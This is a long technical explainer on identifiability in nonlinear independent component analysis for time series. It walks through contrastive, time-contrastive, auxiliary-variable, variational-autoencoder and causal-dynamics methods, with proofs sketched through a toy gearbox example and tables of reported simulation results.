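Sensors sometimes produce extreme values unrelated to the process being measured, and logistic regression is sensitive to these outliers. In *Robust contrastive learning and nonlinear ICA in the presence of outliers*, Sasaki, Takenouchi and colleagues (2019) trace the problem to the ratio of the outlier density to the density of genuine values, which can be enormous in the tails. Suppose genuine values have a Laplace distribution with scale 1, and 1% of values are outliers with scale 3. At a value of 10, the outlier density is about 260 times the genuine one, so outliers are more than twice as common there as genuine values. With enough data, logistic regression accurately learns the density ratio between its classes in the contaminated recording, but finding the sources requires the ratio for genuine values.

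Sasaki and colleagues change the loss to limit the influence of outliers. In logistic regression, the penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit, so a few outlying pairs can dominate the training. They replace the logarithm of the predicted probability with a power of that probability, which is bounded, and use a parameter γ to control the strength of the correction. As γ approaches 0, the method becomes ordinary logistic regression. They prove that even heavy contamination does little harm if the outliers lie well away from the genuine values. The ideal score is then the correct log-ratio plus terms that each depend on only one of the two readings, and these terms disappear when the identifiability proof differentiates with respect to both readings.

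The test used Laplace-driven sources with ρ = 0.7, three-layer mixtures and 65,536 time points, with some source values replaced by outliers. The table gives the mean absolute correlation with the clean sources over ten runs.

| Outliers | PCL | Robust, γ = 1 | Robust, γ = 5 | Robust, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.917 | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.911 |
| 5% | 0.904 | 0.926 | 0.932 | 0.899 |
| 10% | 0.854 | 0.888 | 0.912 | 0.886 |
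| 15% | 0.803 | 0.838 | 0.851 | 0.866 |

The robust version degrades more slowly, but the gains are modest. The standard deviation between runs was as high as 0.06, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The best γ also rises with the share of outliers, which an analyst usually doesn't know. With 1% outliers, the strongest correction did slightly worse than no correction.

### Minimising dependence between whole paths

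Schell and Oberhauser directly minimize the dependence between outputs, which PCL never measures. They choose a family of invertible functions large enough to approximate the true unmixing function, apply each candidate to the recording, and keep the one whose output series are the least dependent. Their identifiability theorems show that a candidate that makes the whole series independent has recovered the sources coordinate by coordinate. The candidates must be invertible because constant outputs would also be perfectly independent. In PCL, a network with constant outputs would fail at the classification task.

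The measure of dependence has to cover all times, since w₁ now may depend on w₂ five steps ago. Schell and Oberhauser use signature cumulants. The signature of a path is a list of integrals along it that multiply its movements at different times, in the order they occur. Signature cumulants combine the averages of these integrals much as ordinary cumulants, such as variances and covariances, combine the averages of powers and products. If two series are independent, the cumulants that measure their joint behaviour are zero. The cumulants are arranged in levels, starting with simple statistics, and an analyst can stop at a chosen level. However, a false solution might make every cumulant up to that level zero while leaving some dependence at higher levels.

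This approach suits irregularly sampled data. Schell and Oberhauser formulate it for signals in continuous time and prove that it is consistent, meaning that its estimates converge to a correct solution as the data grow. Their proof covers the case of a single recording sampled at a finite number of possibly irregular times. PCL needs pairs of samples separated by a fixed time difference, because irregular gaps would mix pairs with different joint distributions.

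### Contrastive learning with a fixed measure of distance

Self-supervised learning, which trains networks on unlabelled data, often uses a task close to that of PCL. Given a reading, the network has to pick out its true successor from among many random readings. The network scores each candidate and converts the scores into probabilities, and training minimises the negative log-probability of the right answer, a loss called InfoNCE. The "successor" may also be a second view of the same object, such as a cropped copy of an image.

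With many random readings, the optimal score is again a log density ratio, plus a free term that can be any function of the current reading. The term is free because adding the same number to every candidate's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) derives a similar result for a version with an extra conditioning variable, where the free term depends on that variable. In the basic version, the free term involves only one of the two times, so it disappears from the mixed derivatives. The eigenvalue argument would therefore also apply to InfoNCE if the score had the form that PCL uses.

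The score usually has a simpler form, such as minus the squared distance between the network's outputs for the two readings. By using this form, the analyst assumes that each source tends to stay where it is and that its random steps follow a particular distribution. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, worked out what can be recovered if this assumption is right. They suppose that the source values are spread evenly over a convex region, such as a box, and that the probability of a step from z to z̃ is proportional to exp(−δ(z, z̃)), where δ is the same measure of distance as in the score. A network that matches this distribution must preserve distances up to a constant factor. Any map that does so is affine, so the sources are recovered up to a linear map and a shift, and they need not have complicated dynamics.

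The choice of distance determines whether the individual sources can be recovered. A rotation preserves Euclidean distance, which corresponds to Gaussian steps, but not the sum of absolute differences, which corresponds to Laplace steps. For example, a step of (1, 0) has length 1 on either measure, but a 45-degree rotation turns it into (0.71, 0.71), for which the sum of absolute differences is 1.41. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that with the sum of absolute differences, and with other distances based on powers other than 2, only the order, signs and scale of the sources remain unknown.

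They tested this with 10 sources spread evenly over a box and mixed by a three-layer network. In the table, "cubic" steps have a log-density proportional to minus the cube of the absolute difference.

| True steps | Steps assumed by the score | Outputs confined to a box | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | Laplace | yes | 98.6% |
| Laplace | Laplace | no | 98.6% |
| Gaussian | Gaussian | yes | 99.8% |
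| Gaussian | Gaussian | no | 58.3% |
| Laplace | Gaussian | no | 59.7% |
| Gaussian | cubic | no | 43.8% |

In the fifth row, the data contain enough information to identify the sources, but the method loses it by using a distance that does not change under rotation. In the third row, the edges of the box probably reveal the axes, although the Gaussian steps do not. Recovery up to a linear map was much less sensitive to wrong assumptions, with an R² of at least 98% in all the main tests. But it collapsed when the source values were more concentrated than the steps between them, because the next reading then looks no closer to the current one than a random reading does.

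The assumed distance can also have the wrong scale, for example if some sources barely change between two readings while others change a lot. *InfoNCE* (2024) gives an identifiability theorem for a modified loss that weights each squared difference separately.

For time series, the more serious problem is the assumption that the system tends to stay where it is. A source with ρ = 0.7 drifts back towards its mean, and a rotating part moves on to a new position. In *Self-supervised contrastive learning performs non-linear system identification*, González Laiz, Schmidt and Schneider (2024) therefore train a second network to predict the next state, and use the distance between the predicted and actual states as the score. They prove that if the hidden state follows an invertible rule plus Gaussian noise with a fixed covariance, the method recovers the state up to a linear map and a shift, and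 the rule in the same coordinates. The theorem allows sources that influence one another, but a single output may combine all of them.

Their simulations used a million time points and compared the method with ordinary InfoNCE, which has no model of the dynamics:

| Hidden dynamics | R² without a dynamics model | R² with one |
|---|---|---|
| Slow rotation in three dimensions | 73.6% | 99.0% |
| Switching between several rotations | 76.8% | 99.5% |
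| Lorenz system (chaotic) | 41.0% | 94.1% |

Ordinary InfoNCE reached 99.7% on the Lorenz system when the noise was large compared with the regular motion, because the assumption that the state stays put was then nearly right. The learned rule for the Lorenz system was less successful than the recovered state. González Laiz and colleagues report that the rule did not predict meaningfully better than assuming no change.

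These guarantees depend on random steps that have the same Gaussian shape everywhere. A curved change of coordinates would stretch those steps more in some places than in others, so it can be detected. A deterministic system has no random steps to compare. *Identify then Realize* (2026) applies contrastive learning to deterministic physical systems, and it therefore aims to recover the state only up to a smooth change of coordinates. Its outputs need not correspond to individual positions or momenta.

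*Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance* (Mikulasch and Zenke, 2026) extends the linear guarantee to sensors that also pick up unpredictable disturbances. It studies a family of losses, including InfoNCE, that reward accurate prediction of the next output. They also reward high entropy, which means spread-out outputs, because constant outputs would be trivially predictable. If the signal has Gaussian transitions with fixed covariance, and the best solution retains all the predictable information, then the signal equals a linear function of the outputs plus a constant.

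The results depend strongly on how the analyst estimates the entropy. With 20 signal dimensions and 15 disturbance dimensions, the R² was 0.99 for an estimator that uses the gradient of the entropy, but 0.44 for one based on kernel density estimates, which corresponds to a common contrastive loss. Both estimators are exact with unlimited data, so the theorem does not account for this difference. Mikulasch and Zenke also show that the remaining linear mixture can be separated into single components if the variances of the Gaussian transitions change with the context.

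## What if the statistics of the sources change over time?

Changes in the sources' statistics can complete a separation that temporal dependence began. They can also make separation possible when the sources have no temporal dependence, as long as the sources' distributions change in different ways during the recording.

Suppose an engineer runs the toy gearbox at three speeds, and each part vibrates most strongly at a different speed. The vibrations are Gaussian with mean zero, have no memory, and have these variances:

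| Speed | Variance of s₁ | Variance of s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 4 | 2 |
| Fast | 2 | 4 |

The mixing function is the same at every speed, so the unknown volume factor cancels when the engineer compares the density of one reading x at two speeds:

log p_medium(x) − log p_slow(x) = ⅜s₁² + ¼s₂² − ½ log 8

log p_fast(x) − log p_slow(x) = ¼s₁² + ⅜s₂² − ½ log 8

With enough data, the engineer can estimate both left-hand sides, which gives two different weighted sums of s₁² and s₂². If the two variances had always risen and fallen together, both differences would depend only on s₁² + s₂². The stirring map leaves this sum unchanged, so the map's effect would be undetectable.

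### Classifying time segments

*Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* turns this comparison into a learning method, time-contrastive learning (TCL):

1. Cut the recording into segments, for example of equal length, and label each reading with the number of its segment.
2. Train a neural network to predict the label from a single reading. The score for each segment must be a weighted sum of n hidden units plus a constant.
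3. Discard the weights and apply linear ICA to the hidden units.

The theorem assumes that the log-density of source i in segment τ is λᵢ(τ) q(sᵢ) plus a constant. The function q is fixed. It is −s²/2 for a Gaussian source with a changing variance and −|s| for a Laplace source with a changing scale. With unlimited data and equal segments, the score for segment τ relative to the first converges to

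log p_τ(x) − log p₁(x) = Σᵢ [λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1)] q(sᵢ) + constant.

If the matrix of differences λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1) has rank n, which requires at least n + 1 segments, the hidden units are an invertible linear mixture of q(s₁), …, q(sₙ). These variables cannot be Gaussian because q is bounded above, so linear ICA can separate them.

The order and scale of the outputs remain undetermined, and so does the sign of each source if q is a square or an absolute value. In principle, the analyst can restore the sign. The readings with sᵢ = 0, where q(sᵢ) reaches its maximum, form a surface that divides the space of readings in two, and the analyst can assign a plus to one side and a minus to the other. According to the paper, this may be very difficult to implement.

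In simulations with 20 Laplace sources, TCL recovered the functions q(sᵢ) reasonably well from nonlinear mixtures, while kTDSEP and two other methods failed. The researchers also trained TCL on magnetic recordings of brain activity from nine resting volunteers. Because the true sources were unknown, they tested the learned features by using them to predict whether a volunteer in a separate session was receiving sounds, images, touch or nothing. TCL's features gave higher accuracy than those of the comparison methods. This is only indirect evidence that TCL recovered the sources, because features can be useful for prediction without being the sources.

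### The auxiliary-variable theorem

The 2019 theorem of Hyvärinen and colleagues covers more general changes. Let u be an auxiliary variable, such as the segment number, the time itself or a class label. The sources must be independent given u:

log p(s | u) = Σᵢ qᵢ(sᵢ, u).

The sources may still be dependent overall. If every part of a gearbox vibrates more under a heavy load, strong vibrations will tend to coincide, but the condition only requires the vibrations to be independent at each given load. It does exclude any u that the analyst computes from the current reading. For example, if x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and u = x₁, then s₁ = u − s₂, so given u, each source determines the other.

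The second condition, the assumption of variability, concerns the 2n derivatives

w(s, u) = (∂q₁/∂s₁, …, ∂qₙ/∂sₙ, ∂²q₁/∂s₁², …, ∂²qₙ/∂sₙ²).

For every s, there must be 2n + 1 values u₀, …, u₂ₙ for which the 2n difference vectors w(s, uⱼ) − w(s, u₀) are linearly independent.

The number 2n + 1 comes from the proof. As in PCL, a classifier learns to distinguish real pairs (x, u) from pairs with a shuffled u, and its score has the form Σᵢ ψᵢ(hᵢ(x), u). Let y = h(x) be the estimated sources, and let v be the map from y to the true sources. At the optimum,

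Σᵢ ψᵢ(yᵢ, u) = Σᵢ qᵢ(vᵢ(y), u) − log p(v(y)),

where p is the density of the sources averaged over u. For two sources, differentiating with respect to y₁ and y₂ removes the left-hand side and gives

Σᵢ [qᵢ″ · (∂vᵢ/∂y₁)(∂vᵢ/∂y₂) + qᵢ′ · ∂²vᵢ/∂y₁∂y₂] = c(y).

The equation contains second derivatives, unlike the one in the two-moment proof, so it has four unknowns, a product of slopes and a second derivative for each source. Subtracting the equation at u₀ from those at u₁, …, u₄ removes c(y) and leaves four equations whose right-hand sides are zero. If the difference vectors are linearly independent, all four unknowns must be zero. Each vᵢ then has at most one nonzero slope, and continuity completes the proof of coordinate-wise recovery. The theorem also requires h to be smooth and invertible.

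### Testing the condition on a changing variance

For one source, the condition requires three values of u whose two difference vectors are not parallel. A Gaussian source with mean zero and standard deviation σ has w = −(s, 1)/σ². The table compares this source at s = 1 with a rounded Laplace source, whose log-density is −√(1 + (s/σ)²) plus a constant.

| Scale σ | w for the Gaussian source | w for the rounded Laplace source |
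|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1.00, −1.00) | (−0.71, −0.35) |
| 2 | (−0.25, −0.25) | (−0.22, −0.18) |
| 3 | (−0.11, −0.11) | (−0.11, −0.09) |

The Gaussian vectors all lie on one line, so no number of segments is enough. The rounded Laplace source gives the differences (0.48, 0.17) and (0.60, 0.26), which are not parallel. At s = 0 its slope is zero for every σ, so the condition fails there, but the result extends to this single value by continuity. Two such sources need five segments, for example with scales (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3).

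A Gaussian source meets the criterion of Hyvärinen and colleagues if its mean changes as well as its variance, because its vector is w = (μ/σ² − s/σ², −1/σ²), and μ/σ² and 1/σ² can then vary separately. They nevertheless describe the Gaussian family as too simple.

When only the variance changes, the variability condition fails, but the squared sources can provably still be recovered up to a linear mixture, as in TCL.

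### The previous reading as auxiliary variable

Now let u be the previous reading, x(t−1). The mixing function is invertible, so knowing this reading is the same as knowing the previous value of every source. Independent series remain independent given those values, and qᵢ becomes log p(sᵢ(t) | sᵢ(t−1)). The classification task is then the one in PCL, and the theorem gives a second proof that temporal dependence can identify the sources.

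The two proofs cover different sources. In a Gaussian autoregressive process, the previous value shifts the mean of the next one. This changes the first derivative of the log-density but not the second, so each source supplies only one of the two directions the theorem requires. The variability condition therefore also excludes the source s(t) = 0.9 tanh s(t−1) + ε(t) with Gaussian innovations, which the two-moment proof covers. Conversely, if the previous value sets only the scale of the next one, and the next value has the rounded Laplace shape, the source is not uniformly dependent but can satisfy the variability condition at every nonzero value.

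### Identifiable variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder consists of an encoder network, which estimates hidden variables from a reading, and a decoder network, which reconstructs the reading from them. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, replace the usual fixed distribution of the hidden variables, which leaves them unidentifiable, with one that depends on u. In their model, the iVAE, each source has a density of the form

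p(sᵢ | u) = [Qᵢ(sᵢ) / Zᵢ(u)] · exp[Tᵢ₁(sᵢ) λᵢ₁(u) + … + Tᵢₖ(sᵢ) λᵢₖ(u)].

This is an exponential family with k statistics Tᵢⱼ for each source. For a Gaussian source with a changing mean and variance, the statistics are s and s². If nk + 1 values of u change the λs in nk linearly independent directions, the data determine the statistics up to a linear map. A scalar u can be enough. In an example from the paper, two sources have variances u and u², and three different positive values of u suffice.

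The remaining linear map often reduces to a reordering. Suppose that two models both fit the data, and that their sources are zero-mean Gaussians with changing variances. Then the true and estimated sources satisfy

s₁² = a ŝ₁² + b ŝ₂² + c.

The left-hand side is never negative and equals zero along a whole curve, where s₁ = 0. If a and b were both positive, the right-hand side could reach its minimum only at a single point. If either were negative, the right-hand side would be negative somewhere. So one of them is zero, and s₁ depends on a single estimated source. Under mild smoothness conditions, Khemakhem and colleagues prove coordinate-wise recovery for k ≥ 2, and for k = 1 if the statistic is not monotonic. If only the means of Gaussian sources change, the statistic is s itself, and a rotation of the sources cannot be detected.

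Exponential families can approximate any density, so the assumption that the sources follow one is less restrictive than it looks. But a closer approximation may need a larger k, and therefore more values of u. With five sources, increasing k from 2 to 10 raises the number of values required from 11 to 51.

In a simulation with five sources and 40 segments of 1,000 samples, the iVAE reached an MCC above 95%, while three autoencoders without an auxiliary variable failed. In another test, the mean of one observed variable was almost enough to identify the segment, so TCL classified the segments accurately without separating the sources. The iVAE can't rely on that mean alone because it has to model the whole distribution of the observed variables. Khemakhem and colleagues extended their theorem to discrete data but withdrew this claim after finding an error in the proof.

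### When the regimes are unknown

An analyst may know that the sources switch between regimes but not when. Dividing the series into equal-length segments can then put several regimes under one label and give the same regime many labels. In *Hidden Markov Nonlinear ICA*, Hälvä and Hyvärinen (2020) instead infer the regime from the data. In their model, all the sources share one hidden state, whereas the two-state sources discussed earlier each switched on their own.

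Their proof first uses a theorem by Gassiat and colleagues, by which the joint distribution of three consecutive readings determines the transition probabilities and the distribution of the readings in each state, up to the naming of the states. The theorem requires a known number of states, linearly independent distributions and a transition matrix of full rank. Full rank requires the next state to depend on the present one, because otherwise all rows of the matrix would be equal and its rank would be 1. Once the theorem has been applied, the state can serve as u, and the argument for exponential families applies if there are at least nk + 1 states.

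The learning algorithm alternates between estimating the probability of each state at each time and updating the source distributions and the unmixing network. Hälvä and Hyvärinen tested it on five sources with 11 states, where each visit to a state lasted 100 steps on average. TCL did best with segments of 500 steps, which would span about five visits. The hidden Markov method recovered the sources better than TCL at every level of nonlinearity. It also identified the state almost perfectly in linear mixtures, but only about 68% of the time in four-layer ones.

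### Recovering innovations

So far, each reading has depended only on the sources at that instant. Morioka, Hälvä and Hyvärinen (2020), in *Independent Innovation Analysis for Nonlinear Vector Autoregressive Process*, allow the observed system to have its own memory:

x(t) = f(x(t−1), s(t)).

Here the s(t) are innovations, such as shocks to an economy, and their effects may depend on the state of the system. The unmixing function must take two consecutive readings as input, so independence alone cannot rule out Darmois ranks computed conditional on the past. The auxiliary variable u rules out this false solution because the true innovations are independent at every value of u, while ranks computed by a single function that ignores u generally are not.

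The proof treats the pair (x(t), x(t−1)) as an invertible mixture of s(t) and x(t−1), and then adapts the theory for auxiliary variables. The innovations must come from an exponential family with k ≥ 2, and u must take at least nk + 1 suitable values. Under these conditions, the innovations can be recovered coordinate-wise.

Economists usually need to recover shocks more precisely than up to a nonlinear rescaling, which changes their relative sizes. Virolainen (2026), in *A fully nonlinear structural vector autoregressive model identified via independent innovation analysis*, therefore fixes the form of the shock distribution. The log-density of a shock e combines e² with a smoothed version of |e|, weighted by S-shaped functions of u. In general, only the order and signs of the shocks then remain unknown, provided that the real shocks have the assumed distribution. Virolainen applied the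 method to US industrial production and oil prices from 1974 to 2026, with an index of economic uncertainty as u, and found that negative oil price shocks had somewhat stronger effects than positive ones.

### Diffusion shifts in continuous time

With stronger assumptions about the noise, two regimes are enough for any number of sources. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics*, study sources that follow a stochastic differential equation,

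ds = F(s) dt + G dW.

The drift F gives the regular part of the motion, and G dW is Gaussian noise that acts independently on each source. Two environments have the same drift and mixing function but different noise variances, which form the diagonal matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂.

Let J be the Jacobian of the map from the true sources to an alternative set that fits the data equally well, with noise variances Σ̃₁ and Σ̃₂. Over a very short interval the noise moves the sources much more than the drift does, so the covariances of the steps must satisfy

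J Σ₁ Jᵀ = Σ̃₁ and J Σ₂ Jᵀ = Σ̃₂.

The first equation alone excludes curved changes of coordinates. If all the noise variances are scaled to 1, J is orthogonal everywhere, and only rigid motions have this property. One environment therefore leaves a rotation or reflection and a shift. Combining the equations gives

J (Σ₂ Σ₁⁻¹) J⁻¹ = Σ̃₂ Σ̃₁⁻¹,

a similarity between diagonal matrices, as in the two-moment proof. If the noise variance of each source changes by a different factor between environments, J has one nonzero entry per row, and the first equation makes the size of that entry constant. The sources are then known up to order, sign, scale and a shift. The drift may couple them, so they need not be independent series.

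In simulations with five sources, the MCC was 0.998 when these factors differed. It was between 0.70 and 0.81 with a single environment or with equal factors, which is consistent with a leftover rotation. Wang and colleagues also analysed accelerometer data from the Hardanger Bridge in Norway, comparing low and high turbulence at similar wind speeds. The true sources were unknown, so they measured how well the outputs of ten training runs agreed. The average correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.60 when they shuffled the turbulence labels. Identifiability requires the runs to agree, but runs that agree could all share the same error.

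### Choosing between memory and change

Methods that use changes in the sources' statistics assume that the mixing function stays the same. If a higher speed also loosens the gearbox casing, the mixing function changes too, and the method may attribute the difference to the sources. An engineer with one long, steady run would do better with a method that uses each source's dependence on its past values, provided that the sensors sample fast enough to capture it.

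Changes in the sources' statistics are more useful for separating them than dependence over time when that dependence is weak or of a kind that doesn't allow separation. For example, if two identical bearings produce Gaussian vibrations, dependence over time isn't enough to separate the vibrations, but an engineer who can vary the bearings' loads independently can separate them. If the bearings always carry the same load, the variances of their vibrations change together, and the vibrations still can't be separated.

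Classifier accuracy on the training task partially checks whether the sources have the structure each method needs. Accuracy at chance level means the classifier has not detected any usable dependence over time, in the case of PCL, or any usable change in the statistics, in the case of TCL. High accuracy is less informative, because a single source may account for all of it.

Hyvärinen and colleagues also propose using memory and change over time together, by taking the previous reading and the time as u. The combination can satisfy the variability condition when neither property does so alone. For Gaussian autoregressive sources whose innovation variance σ² changes over time, the log-density of a source's next value s is −(s − ρs′)²/(2σ²) plus terms that do not involve s, where s′ is the previous value. The mean varies with the previous value and the variance varies with time, so each source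 supplies the two directions that the theorem needs. The sources may have the same ρ, as long as their variances do not change in step.

*Identifiable Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders for Nonlinear and Nonstationary Spatio-Temporal Blind Source Separation* (Sipilä, Nordhausen and Taskinen, 2025) combines autoregression and nonstationarity in an iVAE. It proves that sources with Gaussian innovations can be recovered up to order, sign, scale and a shift if their autoregressive coefficients or innovation variances change enough. In simulations where only the coefficients changed, no other method recovered the sources from nonlinear mixtures. The new method also outperformed the earlier iVAEs when the variances changed, probably because it used the remaining autocorrelation. A drifting mean made the task harder for every method.

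Sipilä and colleagues then forecast air pollution and weather at 58 stations in Athens. Their method had a weighted error of 0.49 when it described time with smooth functions, against 0.56 for the best competitor. The version that divided time into segments had the largest error, 0.84, because its estimated trend jumped between segments. In the simulations, including too many past values reduced accuracy only slightly, but when only the coefficients changed, including too few reduced it much more.

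## What if the sources influence one another?

In a working gearbox, one gear drives the next, so a jolt to one reaches the next a moment later. Their vibrations are therefore not independent time series, and neither the two-moment proof nor PCL applies. A weaker assumption suits such systems better. Each source may depend on the past of all the sources, but given that past, their current values must be independent of one another.

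Write v for the source values one time step earlier. The assumption is

p(s | v) = p₁(s₁ | v) · p₂(s₂ | v) · … · pₙ(sₙ | v).

The condition holds if each source follows its own rule, sₖ = fₖ(v, εₖ), with innovations that are independent of one another and of the past. It excludes influence between sources within a time step and outside shocks that hit two sources at once. Slow sampling can violate it. If a jolt takes a millisecond to travel between two gears and the sensors record once a second, the influence looks instantaneous.

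### A proof from the conditional density

The two-moment proof relied on the Jacobian equation J(u)ᵀ Q(u, v) J(v) = Ξ(u, v), in which Q and Ξ were diagonal. If the second source responds to the past of the first, Ξ has a nonzero entry off the diagonal. The estimated sources may influence one another as well, so Q need not be diagonal either. Then for any invertible J, some Q satisfies the equation, so the equation no longer restricts J. PCL has the same limitation, because its score contains no term that combines the current value of one hidden unit with the previous value of another.

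The independence of the current values given the past is still available, and Yao, Chen and Zhang (2022), in *Temporally Disentangled Representation Learning*, base their proof on it. Suppose that a second set of sources, ŝ, also fits the data and is also independent given the past. Let Hₖᵢ be the slope of the true source sₖ with respect to ŝᵢ, and write ηₖ for log pₖ(sₖ | v). Knowing the past values of either set again amounts to knowing the previous reading, so a change of variables gives

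log p(ŝ | v) = Σₖ ηₖ + log |det H|.

As in the auxiliary-variable proof, differentiating with respect to ŝ₁ and ŝ₂ makes the left-hand side zero. Differentiating again with respect to one of the past values, vₗ, removes the volume term, since H depends only on the current values, and leaves

Σₖ [ (∂³ηₖ/∂sₖ²∂vₗ) · Hₖ₁Hₖ₂ + (∂²ηₖ/∂sₖ∂vₗ) · ∂Hₖ₁/∂ŝ₂ ] = 0.

The 2n unknowns, Hₖ₁Hₖ₂ and ∂Hₖ₁/∂ŝ₂ for each source, do not change with v, but their coefficients do. The theorem requires that for every s the 2n lists of coefficients,

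(∂²ηₖ/∂sₖ∂v₁, …, ∂²ηₖ/∂sₖ∂vₙ) and (∂³ηₖ/∂sₖ²∂v₁, …, ∂³ηₖ/∂sₖ²∂vₙ) for k = 1, …, n,

are linearly independent as functions of v. In other words, no weighted sum of them is zero for every v unless all the weights are zero. Every unknown must then be zero, which gives coordinate-wise recovery as before.

A weighted sum of these coefficients is zero for every v exactly when the same weighted sum of the slopes ∂ηₖ/∂sₖ and curvatures ∂²ηₖ/∂sₖ² does not change with v. The past must therefore shift the slopes and curvatures of the log-densities in 2n linearly independent ways. This is the variability condition of the auxiliary-variable theorem, with the previous reading as the auxiliary variable. That theorem requires the sources to be independent only given the auxiliary variable, so in principle it already covered sources that influence one another. But its time-series model assumed independent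 series, and Yao and colleagues worked out what the condition requires without that assumption.

### The Gaussian exception returns

Suppose sₖ = mₖ(v) + σₖ(v) εₖ, where the innovations εₖ are standard normal. The slope of the log-density is −(sₖ − mₖ)/σₖ² and its curvature is −1/σₖ². The condition then holds exactly when no weighted sum of the 2n functions 1/σₖ² and mₖ/σₖ² is constant in v, unless all the weights are zero.

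If the variances do not depend on the past, each 1/σₖ² is constant, and the condition fails no matter how complicated the functions mₖ are. Yao and colleagues prove that the sources are unidentifiable in this case. If we rescale each source so that its innovations have variance 1 and then rotate the rescaled sources, the rotated innovations are still independent standard normals, so the rotated series are also independent given the past.

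For example, let s₁ and s₂ be separate autoregressive processes with coefficients 0.4 and 0.8 and standard normal innovations. A 45-degree rotation turns them into

w₁(t) = 0.6 w₁(t−1) − 0.2 w₂(t−1) + δ₁(t)

w₂(t) = −0.2 w₁(t−1) + 0.6 w₂(t−1) + δ₂(t),

where δ₁ and δ₂ are independent standard normals. The original sources do not affect each other, whereas w₁ and w₂ do, yet both models give the readings the same distribution. An engineer who knows that the sources are independent series can reject w₁ and w₂, because they are correlated across time. Under the weaker assumption, that correlation is just one source influencing the other.

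The exception is therefore wider than for independent sources. When the sources were independent, one with the rule 0.9 tanh s(t−1) and Gaussian innovations qualified, and Gaussian processes failed only if two of them had the same autocorrelation at every lag. Now every rule with additive Gaussian innovations of constant variance fails. If the rule is invertible, the sources can still be recovered up to a linear map and a shift, by the theorem of González Laiz and colleagues. A second environment with different noise variances can remove the linear map, as Wang and colleagues showed in continuous time.

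Innovations whose variance depends on the past can succeed. Let the means be 0.5v₁ and 0.5v₂, and the variances 1/(1 + v₂²) and 1/(1 + v₁²), so that each source becomes steadier when the other was far from zero. The four functions are

1 + v₂², 0.5v₁(1 + v₂²), 1 + v₁² and 0.5v₂(1 + v₁²),

and no weighted sum of them is constant. But if both sources had the variance 1/(1 + v₁² + v₂²), the difference between their two values of 1/σₖ² would always be zero. A rotation would again leave the innovations independent given the past.

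Sources that follow a linear process can also be identified if their innovations are not Gaussian. Two results cover innovations with a density proportional to exp(−λ|ε|^β), which is Gaussian when β = 2. Yao and colleagues cover β > 2, where the tails are lighter than Gaussian, except for β = 3. The earlier *Learning Temporally Causal Latent Processes from General Temporal Data* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2021) covers β < 2, where the tails are heavier, provided that the matrix of transition coefficients has full rank for at least one lag.

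The result for β > 2 seems to need a similar condition. As stated, it requires only that each source depends on at least one past value. If β = 4 and there are two sources, each equal to 0.5v₁ plus an innovation, the coefficients in the theorem are proportional to e₁², e₁, e₂² and e₂, where eₖ = sₖ − 0.5v₁. These functions of v are linearly dependent because e₁² − e₂² = (s₁ − s₂)(e₁ + e₂) for every v. A full-rank matrix avoids the problem because e₁ and e₂ can then vary separately.

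### Learning the rules and the graph

Both of these papers train a variational autoencoder whose prior is a learned model of the dynamics. For each source, a network rₖ takes the estimated current value and all the estimated past values, and returns an estimate of the innovation, ε̂ₖ. The log-density of the current values given the past is then

Σₖ [ log p(ε̂ₖ) + log |∂rₖ/∂ŝₖ| ].

This expression treats the innovations as independent, so training favours estimated sources whose innovations are independent. The 2021 method is called LEAP and the 2022 method is called TDRL.

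Yao and colleagues tested TDRL on simulated sources whose innovation variance depended on the past, where it reached an MCC of 0.954. PCL, which assumes independent series, reached 0.516, and a Kalman variational autoencoder, which models the dynamics, reached 0.832. TDRL can also use known regime changes. When the rules changed between regimes, its MCC was 0.958, compared with 0.726 for LEAP. These scores show that TDRL can work when the theorems' conditions hold, but they don't show how often that happens, because the data were generated to satisfy those conditions.

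TDRL found three sources in motion-capture recordings of 11 walks by one person. They seemed to be pitch, yaw and roll, with a link between pitch and roll. Nobody knows the true sources, so this result is only suggestive.

Coordinate-wise recovery also reveals which sources influence which. We draw an arrow from source j to source k if sₖ still depends on vⱼ when all the other past values are known. Rescaling a source does not add or remove arrows, and every arrow points forward in time. The arrows represent causes only if no hidden process outside the model drives several sources. Recovery up to a linear map is not enough to determine the arrows. In the Gaussian example, one of the two models has no arrows between the sources and the other has two.

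### Preferring fewer arrows

An analyst who prefers the model with fewer arrows would choose s₁ and s₂ in that example. Lachapelle, Rodriguez and colleagues formalized this preference as mechanism sparsity in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021). They assume that each source depends on only a few past sources, or that each observed action affects only a few sources. They first prove that the sources can be recovered up to a linear map, then use either kind of sparsity to remove the remaining mixing.

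A preference for sparsity can select one set of sources when several fit the readings, but it can select the wrong one. If the true sources were w₁ and w₂, which influence each other, the same preference would still select s₁ and s₂. If both autoregressive coefficients are 0.4, sparsity can't distinguish between rotations, because none of them has arrows between the sources. The theory therefore depends on the pattern of true influences as well as their number. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024), a later paper from the same group, extends the approach to partial disentanglement, in which some sources may stay mixed with others.

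### Regimes that nobody has labelled

LEAP's other theorem lets the innovations change between known regimes and requires at least 2n + 1 regimes. In many recordings, nobody has marked the regimes. Song, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Temporally Disentangled Representation Learning under Unknown Nonstationarity*, assume instead that an unobserved regime follows a Markov chain, as in the hidden Markov method of Hälvä and Hyvärinen. Unlike in that method, the sources may depend on one another's past within each regime.

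Their proof has two stages. The first identifies the regimes, using a theorem by Balsells-Rodas and colleagues on switching processes. Within each regime, the next source values must be Gaussian given the present ones, and their means and covariances must be analytic functions (locally equal to a power series) that differ between regimes. Under these conditions, the data determine each regime's transition law and the switching probabilities, up to the naming of the regimes. To apply this result to the readings, Song and colleagues also require the mixing function to be analytic and to preserve volume. This is a severe restriction, and even the toy gearbox violates it.

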